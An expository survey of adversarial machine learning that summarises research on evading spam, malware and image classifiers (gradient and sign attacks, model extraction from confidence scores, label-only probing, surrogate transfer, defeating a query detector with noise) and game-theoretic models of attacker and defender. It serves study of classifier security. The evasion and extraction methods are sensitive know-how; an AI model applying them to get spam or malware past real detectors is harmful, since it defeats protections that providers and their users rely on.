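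Suppose a detector computes a score g(x) and flags any item that scores zero or more. The gradient of g gives how fast the score changes as each feature increases. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can calculate this gradient and move the features a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Biggio and colleagues' attack repeats this step until the score no longer falls appreciably. It works much like projected gradient descent, but it lowers the detector's score instead of raising the loss.

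The gradient of a linear score is the list of its weights, and it is the same for every input. For example, if three features have weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and the attacker may change them by a total of 0.3, reducing the third feature by 0.3 lowers the score the most, by 0.6.

To show what the attack does to an image, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They let the attack change the 784 grey values of a 3 by at most 5,000 steps in total, 2.5% of the largest possible change. The classifier labelled the altered image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

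Their more practical test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. At a threshold that flagged 0.5% of harmless files, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples) missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Since the gradient never changed, the attack added the same keyword until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

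The plain gradient attack evaded neural networks much less often, mainly because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewarded similarity to known harmless files. This gave the search a direction, and it evaded the networks far more often. A designer who had run only the plain gradient attack would have overestimated the networks' security.

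### One step on every pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a faster attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss L once and moves every feature by the same amount:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes each feature in the direction given by the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to that feature. The sign is 1 where increasing the feature raises the loss and −1 where decreasing it does. The method suits a budget that limits the change to each feature separately, as the usual budget for images does.

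If a linear classifier has weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and each feature can change by at most 0.1, an attacker can lower the score most by reducing the first and third features by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 0.35. With 10,000 features and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the same method moves the score by 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of 0.1 would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.1 if all the weights were the same size. An image classifier can therefore withstand random noise but fail under deliberate changes that are no larger.

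The method altered a photograph too slightly to see, and GoogLeNet, a well-known image network, classified it differently. Another type of network, called maxout, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so that small effects add up much as they do in the arithmetic above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper traced the pieces along the path from an image to its altered version. The path crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation, on the grounds that the explanation requires the network to be linear around the image. The result shows that the networks are not strictly linear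 there, but neighbouring pieces could still have similar slopes, in which case the small effects would add up anyway. The attack works whether or not the explanation is correct.

### Queries that return a score

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters can still submit inputs and learn from the outputs. The attacker learns more when the classifier returns its confidence along with the label. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe how Tramèr and colleagues used these confidence values to copy models from commercial prediction services.

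Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, reports a confidence of

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w is the list of weights and β a constant. The attacker can undo the formula, since ln[p / (1 − p)] = w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives him one linear equation, and with d features he has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2 and β is −1. The attacker submits an item with every feature at zero, gets a confidence of 0.27, and calculates that β is −1. He then sets the first feature to 1 and gets 0.38, which corresponds to a score of −0.5, so the first weight must be 0.5. He finds the other two weights with two more queries.

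The obvious countermeasure to model extraction is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues still extracted models from more than 99% of their targets, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Queries that return only a label

Lowd and Meek asked what a spammer can do if he sees only the labels a filter assigns. He starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and he can submit any others he likes. He also has a measure of how far each possible email is from the one he would ideally send. He wants to find the closest email that the filter passes, and he does not need to learn anything else about the filter.

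Lowd and Meek call this adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable, for a given family of costs, if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost passing item with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. The family is ACRE k-learnable if an algorithm with the same limit on queries always finds a passing item whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

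Some classifiers don't meet the definition. For example, if a filter passes only two messages and the spammer has the one that suits him less, he can find the other only by a lucky guess or an enormous search.

Linear classifiers with continuous features are much easier. Take the weights 0.5, −1 and 2 again, now unknown to the attacker:

1. He turns the blocked item into the passed one, a feature at a time. When the label flips, the feature he has just changed must have some weight. Say it is the third.
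2. He halves the interval between the two values of that feature again and again until he has an item that only just passes.
3. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so he can call the third weight 1. He lowers the third feature by 1, which puts the item one unit below the threshold.
4. He raises the first feature in growing steps until the filter blocks the item, then narrows down the crossing point by halving. It takes a change of 4, so the first weight is 1/4. He has to lower the second feature by 2, so its weight is −1/2.

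The attacker now has 0.25, −0.5 and 1, which are the true weights divided by 2. The search along each feature takes few queries because doubling and halving cover a wide range quickly.

The lowest-cost way to evade the classifier is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. If a unit of change to each of three features costs 1, 1 and 5, and the ratios of weight to cost are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.2, the attacker changes the second feature. Since he knows the weights only approximately, Lowd and Meek guarantee a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. He can make ε as small as he likes by sending more queries.

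This search does not work on yes-or-no features because they cannot change gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, the spammer can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts with the email that passes and lists its differences from the spam he wants to send. He undoes a difference, or replaces two with a single new one, whenever the email would still pass. He stops when neither move works. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would do more to get the email past the filter than some two of his combined, so he would have made that replacement before stopping.

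They tested an optimized version of this attack on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the spammer can use | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
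|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The worst disguise changed 50% more words than the minimum, while the guarantee allowed up to 100% more. Knowing fewer of the features hardly hindered the spammer. With 1,000 random words in place of the dictionary, he changed a few more words and needed less than a tenth of the queries. These figures exclude the runs that could not start because he found no word that flipped the label, which were 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of the others.

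The weak point of these attacks is the number of queries they need. In their poster on the work, Lowd and Meek call the counts reasonable and suggest sending queries in parallel, but a provider might well notice 9,000 test emails, let alone 261,000. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse and expected a spammer with some knowledge of the subject to need far fewer queries. They left open whether anything the spammer learned would still be useful after the filter retrained.

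### Evading without reverse engineering

An attacker can evade a classifier without knowing its weights. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers for which either the blocked items or the passed items form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. These include linear classifiers and detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

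Suppose the blocked items form a convex set, and the attacker wants to disguise one of them with the smallest total change to its three features. To test whether a total change of 4 units or less is enough, he changes one feature at a time by 4 units, both up and down, which takes six queries. If the filter blocks all six versions, convexity implies that it also blocks every mixture of them, so no disguise within 4 units exists. If it passes one, he has a disguise. Either way, he picks a new total and tries again. If he knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 16 units, five rounds bring him within 10% of it. That takes at most 30 queries for three features and 10,000 for a thousand.

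Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. But Nelson and colleagues show that an attacker can still efficiently find an evasion of near-minimal cost, whichever side of the boundary is convex, as long as costs add up across features. They assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of them, and faces a classifier that doesn't change during the attack. They also ignore the attacker's need to stay unnoticed, because they want to find the best possible attack rather than a realistic one.

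### Label-only attacks on images

Neural networks generally fall outside these guarantees, but recent attacks on them need surprisingly few queries. The attack that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* starts with a direction in which to change the image, given as one sign per pixel value. It derives this direction from the image's own patterns, without any queries. The attack then flips the signs of groups of pixels and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also prove that an earlier attack of this kind approaches the fast gradient sign method, so an attacker who sees only labels can gradually recover what Goodfellow's attacker computes from the parameters.

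On 200 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 network 55% of the time with up to 50 queries per image, 66% with up to 100, and 97.5% with up to 1,000. With the limit at 1,000, the median successful attack took 36 queries. HopSkipJump, an older attack, succeeded 15% of the time with up to 100 queries. However, these tests allowed fairly large changes to the images. Each value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet.

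Robust training made the attack much less successful. With 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded about half the time against a robustly trained ImageNet network and about a fifth of the time against a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network.

A provider can also look for suspicious queries. Blacklight, a defence that flags a series of near-identical inputs, detected most of the attacks in their original form. After Liu, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the queries, it detected none, and the attack fooled the classifier on 43% of images within 100 queries.

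An attacker can get more from each query to the target by using another model. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, used a public model to find a small set of promising directions in which to change the input, and searched only those. The public model could differ from the target in both design and training data. For example, they used photographs of faces to prepare attacks on a classifier of bird species. In one score-based attack, the median change needed to fool the target, measured as straight-line distance, fell from more than 10 to about 4 or less.

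### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker with no access to the classifier can train his own model, called a surrogate, and attack it with full knowledge of how it works. He then submits the altered item to the real classifier and hopes that it works there too.

The linear example shows why an attack computed on a surrogate might also work on the target. Suppose the target's weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and a surrogate trained on similar data has weights of 0.4, −1.2 and 1.5. Because the signs agree, the fast gradient sign method makes the same change for both models. If it changes each feature by 0.1, it lowers the target's score by the full 0.35. The attack can still work when some of the surrogate's signs are wrong. If the target has 10,000 weights of 0.01 and the surrogate gets 70% of the signs right, the same change per feature lowers the score by 4, compared with 10 if every sign were right.

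*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, reported that many images altered to fool one neural network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. According to a survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), this transfer is easiest between networks of the same design trained on different data, harder between networks of different designs, and hardest between networks for different tasks. The survey also cites work by Papernot and colleagues in which attacks transferred between neural networks and other methods, such as decision trees.

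In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data. This attacker trained a surrogate classifier on 100 files labeled by the target, and evaded the target only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge. True labels worked about as well as the target's, so the attacker didn't need to query the target.

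Papernot and colleagues trained surrogate classifiers on labels from commercial services, then altered images to fool the surrogates. According to Kumar and Mehta, MetaMind's service mislabelled 84% of the altered images, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%.

Attacks do not always transfer between models. Mądry and colleagues found that fewer attacks carried over between networks that were larger or that had been trained against stronger attacks. The 2017 survey mentions a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues, who argued that transfer may not be an inherent property of neural networks. The linear example also suggests that transfer depends on the two models relying on similar features.

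### Whether to announce a defence

If surrogates work best when they resemble the target, a defender might gain by hiding what kind of model she uses. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the value of hiding whether the classifier has any defence against adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, using both defended and undefended surrogates.

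Attackers generally did better when their surrogate matched the target. For one attack on ImageNet, called VNI-FGSM, the targets mislabelled these shares of images:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Without an attack, the error rates were 24.2% and 28.3%.

If the defender has to announce her choice of classifier, she picks a defended one, the attacker picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. If she can keep her choice secret, she chooses at random, with a 21.5% chance of using an undefended classifier. The error rate is then 36.1%, about a third of a percentage point lower, whichever surrogate the attacker picks.

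Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Openness left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, openness left the defender worse off by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

The study concludes that transparency can conflict with security. Its results support that, but they also show that hiding whether the classifier has a defence helps the defender little. A sensible attacker already assumes that it has one, and in the VNI-FGSM example he would use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time without being told. The defender also benefits from the secret only if she sometimes deploys the weaker classifier. Disclosing which defence she uses, or its parameters, could harm her much more, but the study did not measure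 that.

They also found, more importantly in practice, that defended classifiers that had seemed nearly immune to attackers without access were vulnerable. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 points, while the best one with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2.

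### Judging a defence against full knowledge

Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key. One can argue similarly that designers of classifiers should judge a defence by how well it holds up against an attacker who knows everything, because secrets leak and designers can't tell how much an attacker has learned.

There is fairly strong evidence that attackers can get around the secrecy of a classifier's parameters. They may steal the parameters, reconstruct them from queries or approximate them with a surrogate model. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the most effective transfer attack that Fenaux and colleagues tested produced an error rate of 98.4%, so keeping the parameters secret gave those networks almost no protection. Transfer was less effective on ImageNet, where the highest rate was 71.1%. A classifier also has no real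 equivalent of a cryptographic key, which its owner can replace with an unrelated one. A designer who retrains a classifier on similar data will probably get a model with similar weaknesses.

A designer may use a result that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier either as an upper bound on the harm or as a forecast of what attackers will do.

The best attack by someone with full knowledge of the classifier sets an upper bound on the damage that less informed attackers can do with the same aim and the same permitted changes, because the fully informed attacker can ignore some of what he knows and do whatever they would have done. Nelson and colleagues analyse the best possible attack to understand where a classifier is vulnerable.

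Most objections to assuming full knowledge do not apply when the assumption is used to set an upper bound on losses. Lowd and Meek call the assumption unrealistic, and Fenaux and colleagues say that companies usually guard their parameters closely. Liu, Shi and colleagues point out that large numbers of queries cost money and can set off alarms. Frequent retraining may leave an attacker with out-of-date information, and a criminal may never compute a gradient. If these points are right, actual losses should be lower than the bound, as expected of an upper bound. The objections are serious only if a designer predicts that attackers will do as much damage as the full-knowledge test did.

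Some of them are also stronger objections to the forecast than others. Fenaux and colleagues argue that limiting the number of queries can largely stop query attacks. Such limits would have worked well against Lowd and Meek's spammer, who needed thousands of queries, but they work less well against an attack that makes the classifier mislabel half of the images within 50 queries, particularly if the attacker can open several accounts.

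A test measures only the damage done by the attacks the researchers tried, so it can underestimate the upper bound on damage if a better attack exists. The plain gradient attack on Biggio's neural networks had full knowledge but did less damage than the version that imitated harmless files. Only a mathematical proof or an exact search for the best attack gives a true upper bound for the changes it covers.

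Even a true bound on the miss rate doesn't determine which of two classifiers to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that detector A misses 40% of malware when attackers have full knowledge and 35% when they rely on surrogates, while detector B misses 60% with full knowledge and 10% with surrogates. A has the lower worst-case miss rate, but B misses less malware overall unless attackers have full knowledge in more than about 56% of attacks. A designer who can tolerate a 40% miss rate can choose A without estimating what attackers know. If she can't, or if she wants the detector that will probably miss less, she needs to estimate how often attackers obtain the parameters, and a full-knowledge test doesn't provide that estimate.

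## Who moves first, and whether play settles down

An attacker can study a classifier only after its designer has chosen it, so what the attacker can know depends on who moves first. Each order of play has its own solution.

In simultaneous play, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and replies. The leader picks the strategy that gives it the best result after that reply. In alternating play, each side answers the other's latest move and doesn't look further ahead.

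Fenaux and colleagues treat surrogate attacks as simultaneous play, because the attacker has no access to the target. They treat full-knowledge and query attacks as Stackelberg games, in which the defender moves first. By the same reasoning, the designer of a malware detector moves first if the detector runs on customers' phones, where an attacker can take it apart. A bank is closer to simultaneous play if outsiders can neither see nor test its fraud model. The contest over image spam was alternating play.

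### Text or headers

Suppose a designer can make a spam filter rely on either an email's text or its headers, the lines that record where the email came from. A spammer can disguise one of the two, and his email gets through only if the filter relies on the one he disguised. Getting through is worth 1 to him and −1 to the designer. Disguising text lowers his payoff by 0.4, and disguising headers lowers it by 0.1. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives the spammer's payoff and then the designer's.

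| | Filter relies on text | Filter relies on headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer disguises text | 0.6, −1 | −0.4, 0 |
| Spammer disguises headers | −0.1, 0 | 0.9, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the filter relies on text, the spammer disguises text. The designer then prefers to rely on headers, so the spammer disguises headers instead, and the designer goes back to text.

An equilibrium exists only if both sides choose at random. Let p be the probability that the filter relies on text. Disguising text earns the spammer p − 0.4 on average, and disguising headers earns him (1 − p) − 0.1. The two are equal at p = 0.65, where each earns him 0.25. At any other p he would always pick the same disguise, and the designer would respond by relying on the other part of the email. If he disguised one part more often, she would always rely on the other, so he has to disguise each half the time,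 and half the spam gets through.

How often the designer relies on text depends on the spammer's costs. If disguising text cost him 0.6, she would rely on it 75% of the time, but half the spam would still get through. In this equilibrium, raising the cost of a disguise reduces the spammer's profit but not the share of spam that reaches people.

### Announcing the odds

Suppose the designer moves first and announces that the filter will rely on text 64% of the time, choosing at random for each email. Disguising text would earn the spammer 0.24 and disguising headers 0.26, so he disguises headers, and 36% of the spam gets through. By raising the 64% toward 65% without reaching it, she can reduce the share that gets through to just above 35%. If she commits to one fixed choice instead, he disguises whatever the filter relies on, and all the spam gets through.

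Announcing the odds helps the designer because the game is not zero-sum. She cares only whether the spam gets through, but the spammer also cares how much effort the disguise takes, so she can steer him towards the easier disguise, which her filter usually catches. If the effort of disguising text were set at 0.6, she could announce odds of almost 75% and let through only about 25% of the spam. Making disguise harder does protect recipients when the designer can commit to the odds she announces.

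In a zero-sum game, a defender who picks a classifier at random with the best odds neither gains nor loses by announcing those odds. Fenaux and colleagues found that openness about a defence can make a classifier less secure, but their game is zero-sum and their open defender can only announce one fixed choice. The small losses they measured come from revealing which classifier was drawn. In their model, a defender who published the best odds but kept each draw secret would lose nothing.

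Some games do have stable fixed choices. For the VNI-FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues found that a defended target has an error rate of 29.5% when the attacker uses a defended surrogate and 15.7% when the surrogate is undefended. An undefended target has an error rate of 29.8% when the surrogate is defended. If both sides choose "defended", neither gains by switching alone, so the order of moves makes no difference.

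### Taking turns

In Dalvi's one-round spam model, the two sides alternate, and play stops after each has replied once. Dalvi and colleagues state that an equilibrium always exists in one special case, binary costs, where each change either costs the spammer one unit or is impossible. In that case, an algorithm can find the equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible emails.

The theorem doesn't specify whether the players may choose at random. If they may, the equilibrium's existence follows from John Nash's 1950 proof that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one. The theorem's new contribution would then be how fast an algorithm can find the equilibrium, but this is little help in practice because the designer would need to know the probability of every possible email.

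Without binary costs, finding an equilibrium is even harder. A filter either passes or blocks each possible email. Ten words allow 1,024 emails and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ filters, a number with 309 digits. The best general methods that Dalvi and colleagues knew of could take time exponential in the number of strategies. They simulated many rounds of alternating play on Ling-Spam instead of looking for an equilibrium.

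In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and adds the words that best fool this model. The designer responds with an adversary-aware filter. Her filter did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but play never settled down, and her utility alternated between two values.

This happens because retraining changes which words the model treats as signs of legitimate email. Suppose spammers add "meeting" to their emails. Much of the next round's spam then contains "meeting", so a model trained on that round no longer treats the word as a sign of legitimate email. The spammers switch to "Thursday", and "meeting" disappears from spam. A round later, the retrained model treats "meeting" as a sign of legitimate email again, and spammers can reuse it.

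This is the same cycle as in the text-and-headers game with fixed choices. It probably arises partly because each new model in the simulation learned only from the latest round. Several rounds of mail would have included spam with both words, so a filter trained on them might not rely on either word.

### Conditions for a single equilibrium

Some games have several equilibria, so a designer who wants to play an equilibrium strategy also has to know which one to follow. If the two sides follow different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) derived conditions under which a game with simultaneous moves has exactly one equilibrium.

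Their filter computes a score w·x, where w is its list of weights, and blocks emails with positive scores. The designer picks w while the senders change each email from x to x'. In the version called Nash logistic regression, with all emails counting equally, each side minimizes a cost:

- Designer: average of ln(1 + e^(−y w·x')) + (ρ₁/2) ‖w‖²
- Senders: average of ln(1 + e^(w·x')) + (ρ₂/2) × average of ‖x' − x‖²

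Here y is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line length. The designer's loss grows with wrong scores and large weights, and the senders' loss grows with high scores and large changes. The senders include legitimate ones, who also dislike having their mail blocked.

The equilibrium exists and is unique if the two costs meet these conditions:

- Both loss functions are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), and both sides choose from bounded, convex sets. Word features break this rule, because an email can't contain half a word. The designer can pretend that it can, which makes her filter more defensive than it needs to be, though less so than a worst-case filter.
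- The two losses have the same curvature at every score. Brückner and colleagues call this a crucial restriction. The two logarithms above satisfy it.
- The penalties are large enough. For the costs above, ρ₁ρ₂ must be at least 1.
- The cost of changing one email does not depend on how the senders change the others, or else both sides give each email the same weight.

If senders can easily change their mail, so that ρ₂ is only 0.1, the designer has to set ρ₁ to at least 10 to meet the condition on penalties. That keeps her weights small and stops her from relying heavily on patterns in old mail that new mail may not follow.

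*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) stated conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The 2012 paper replaces the proof and tests the new conditions on samples of 400 emails, using two algorithms with random starting points. The algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when the penalties met the condition, and also when ρ₁ was a quarter of the required size. When ρ₁ was much smaller, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

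The designer sets ρ₁, but ρ₂ describes the senders. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate both from the most recent training mail. This worked for ρ₁, but changing ρ₂ barely affected the filter's performance on that mail, so they had little basis for choosing it. A designer therefore can't easily tell whether her own penalty is large enough.

### Letting the filter go first

Simultaneous play assumes the spammer knows nothing about the filter the designer has picked. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) point out that a spammer who can probe the filter breaks this assumption. In their model, the designer commits to the weights w, and the senders see them before changing their mail.

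Problems of this kind are hard in general, because every filter the designer considers requires her to solve the senders' problem as well. Brückner and Scheffer simplify it by working out the senders' best reply in advance. With a linear score and a penalty on squared distance, a sender does best to move each email directly against the weights:

x' = x − t w

The score falls by t‖w‖². In the simplest version, the sender's loss is the score itself and t is 1/ρ₂. With weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5.25, and ρ₂ at 10, the sender lowers every score by 0.525. If the designer halves all the weights, the original scores halve too, but the sender can lower them by only about 0.13, a quarter as much. The designer can include this reply in her training problem and look for the weights that do best after it.

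They tested three versions. In the worst-case version, the senders want to maximize the designer's loss. In the linear version, they want the lowest score they can get. In the logistic version, they also want low scores, but gain little from further lowering the score of an email that already passes easily. The tests used four email collections, one of them from an email provider and covering 2007 to 2010. Each filter learned from 400 old emails and then classified later mail in chronological order. The later mail in each collection was split into 20 parts, and the table counts how many of the 80 parts showed one filter doing significantly better or worse than another.

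| Filter | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against the Nash filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, logistic | 72 better, 0 worse | – |
| Stackelberg, logistic | 57 better, 5 worse | 16 better, 14 worse |
| Stackelberg, linear | 48 better, 6 worse | 17 better, 33 worse |
| Stackelberg, worst-case | 29 better, 0 worse | 2 better, 57 worse |

Brückner and Scheffer stress that the logistic Stackelberg filter won more comparisons than it lost against every other filter. But its 16-to-14 record against the Nash filter is close to a tie, and the Nash filter beat ordinary logistic regression more often than the Stackelberg filter did. The assumed motive made a larger difference than the order of moves. The two logistic filters, which assume that senders just want their mail delivered, did far better than the filter that assumes saboteurs.

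The model applies the same penalty to changes by legitimate senders and spammers. When this penalty was low, it predicted about 32 added or deleted words per spam email but, as one would hope, only 3 per legitimate one, since senders whose mail already passes gain little by altering it.

These tests can't show who moves first, because the emails came from archives and their senders had never seen the filters and could not adapt to them. The archives do show how spam changed over several years, and filters designed to anticipate changes did better. On a collection that covered only about three months, the game-based filters had no significant advantage over logistic regression. On the email provider's collection, their advantage shrank when all the filters had more training mail.

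### Letting the attacker go first

In the opposite order, the designer waits to see the attack and then retunes her classifier. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, illustrate this with malware that sends spam from hijacked computers. A detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker can avoid detection by sending almost none, but then he earns almost nothing. The designer can lower the threshold, but if she lowers it too far, she flags too many ordinary computers. The attacker therefore picks the most profitable volume that she will not find worth blocking, and neither side changes its strategy after that.

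Brückner and Scheffer object that this order contradicts the usual idea of an adversarial problem, because the attacker reveals his change before the designer commits to anything. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues answer that the designer has already made the more important choice of which features to monitor, and that only the tuning comes afterwards.

They use the equilibrium to decide whether a feature is worth having. A feature may separate spam from legitimate mail very well at first and become useless once attackers adapt to it. In an earlier and shorter paper, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, they simulated this with six artificial features. An attacker earned 1 for each hostile item that got through, minus an amount proportional to how far he changed it.

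When the designer weighted false alarms and misses equally, the attacker earned 0.19 per item without disguise. If disguise did not reduce his profit, he could raise this to 0.50. If each unit of change reduced his profit by 0.2, the best disguise the program found earned him only 0.20. When the designer weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, the corresponding figures were 0.61, 0.98 and 0.63. A moderate penalty for disguise removed nearly all its benefit, although the program searched only a limited set of transformations and could have missed a better one.

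Kantarcioglu and colleagues also state, without proof, that once play reaches this equilibrium neither side has a reason to leave it in later rounds. This holds only if the attacker is patient. Once the designer has fixed her threshold, he might earn more in the next round by changing his volume, and he holds back only because he expects her to retune the threshold in response. Dalvi's simulated spammer did not look ahead in this way, which helps explain why play in that game kept cycling.

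The spammer in the text-and-headers game also does badly if he moves first with a fixed choice. If he always disguises headers, the filter relies on text and blocks all his spam. He has to randomize too, and by disguising each part half the time he gets half his spam through.

### Classifiers that choose at random

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio studied randomization in simultaneous play and let the designer use any type of classifier. Their attacker picks an item v and earns a reward R(v) even if the classifier catches him, for example when a fraudulent app makes some sales before the store removes it. If caught, he loses a fixed amount c. The designer gains what the attacker loses, minus the losses from false alarms on ordinary users, whose behaviour both sides know.

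They found that the designer must randomize, but only over a small set of simple classifiers. Each one flags every item whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold. Logistic regression, by contrast, draws a boundary of the same shape whatever the attacker wants.

An invented example shows where the odds come from. A hijacked computer earns its controller $4 a day if it sends 400 emails, $5 if it sends 500 and $6 if it sends 600, and losing the computer costs him $10. If the designer detects these volumes with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, the controller makes $2 on average from each and has no reason to prefer one. To keep him indifferent, each extra dollar he earns has to raise the chance of detection by ten percentage points. The designer can arrange this by drawing her threshold at random, with a 10% chance that it falls between 400 and 500 and another 10% that it falls between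 500 and 600.

The attacker's best strategy is to imitate ordinary users, but only within the range of behaviour that serves him well. If ordinary computers send 400 emails twice as often as they send 500, he should do the same. If he sent 500 relatively more often than they do, the classifier's designer would gain by flagging that volume every time.

Randomizing protects the designer only if no single disguise works against all the classifiers she might draw. The text-and-headers game assumed that the spammer could disguise only one part. If he could disguise both for 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, all his spam would get through whatever odds she chose, and he would earn 0.5 on every email, twice what he gets in equilibrium. At odds of 65%, he would avoid disguising both only if it cost him more than 0.75.

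A spammer can also get around a randomized filter by resending. If the filter makes a new random choice for every email and relies on text 65% of the time, a spammer who sends four copies with disguised headers has an 82% chance that at least one arrives. The designer could have the filter choose once a day instead, but the spammer could then send a test email in the morning to find out what it relies on that day.

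In the image experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, the defender gained at most about one percentage point by randomizing. They suggest that mixing different kinds of defence might help more, but did not test this. Attacks that transfer between classifiers limit how much mixing similar ones can help.

### When the opponent makes mistakes

All these solutions assume that the other side replies as well as it can. Dalvi and colleagues call this assumption highly unrealistic for spammers and add that standard game theory offers no guidance when it is false. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the designer plays a Nash equilibrium and the attacker deviates from it, both may do arbitrarily badly. Their Stackelberg filter assumes that the spammer minimizes his costs, but not that the equilibrium is unique or that he is ignorant of the filter.

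In the text-and-headers game, a designer can calculate her loss under each approach. The third column below gives the share of spam that gets through when the spammer behaves as she expects. The last column gives the share when he picks the disguise that is worst for her, either because he makes a mistake or because she has misjudged his costs.

| Approach | Filter relies on text | Gets through as expected | Gets through at worst |
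|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a spammer expected to disguise headers | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash equilibrium | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Announced odds near the limit | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| Announced odds with a margin | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Minimax: the least bad worst case | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The designer's Nash strategy lets through as much spam as even odds do when the spammer also plays his Nash strategy, and it can let through more when he doesn't. Its odds are chosen to make him indifferent between the two disguises, which is necessary for a stable outcome but doesn't protect the designer. His mistakes may also help her, since the filter lets through only 35% of spam if he always disguises headers.

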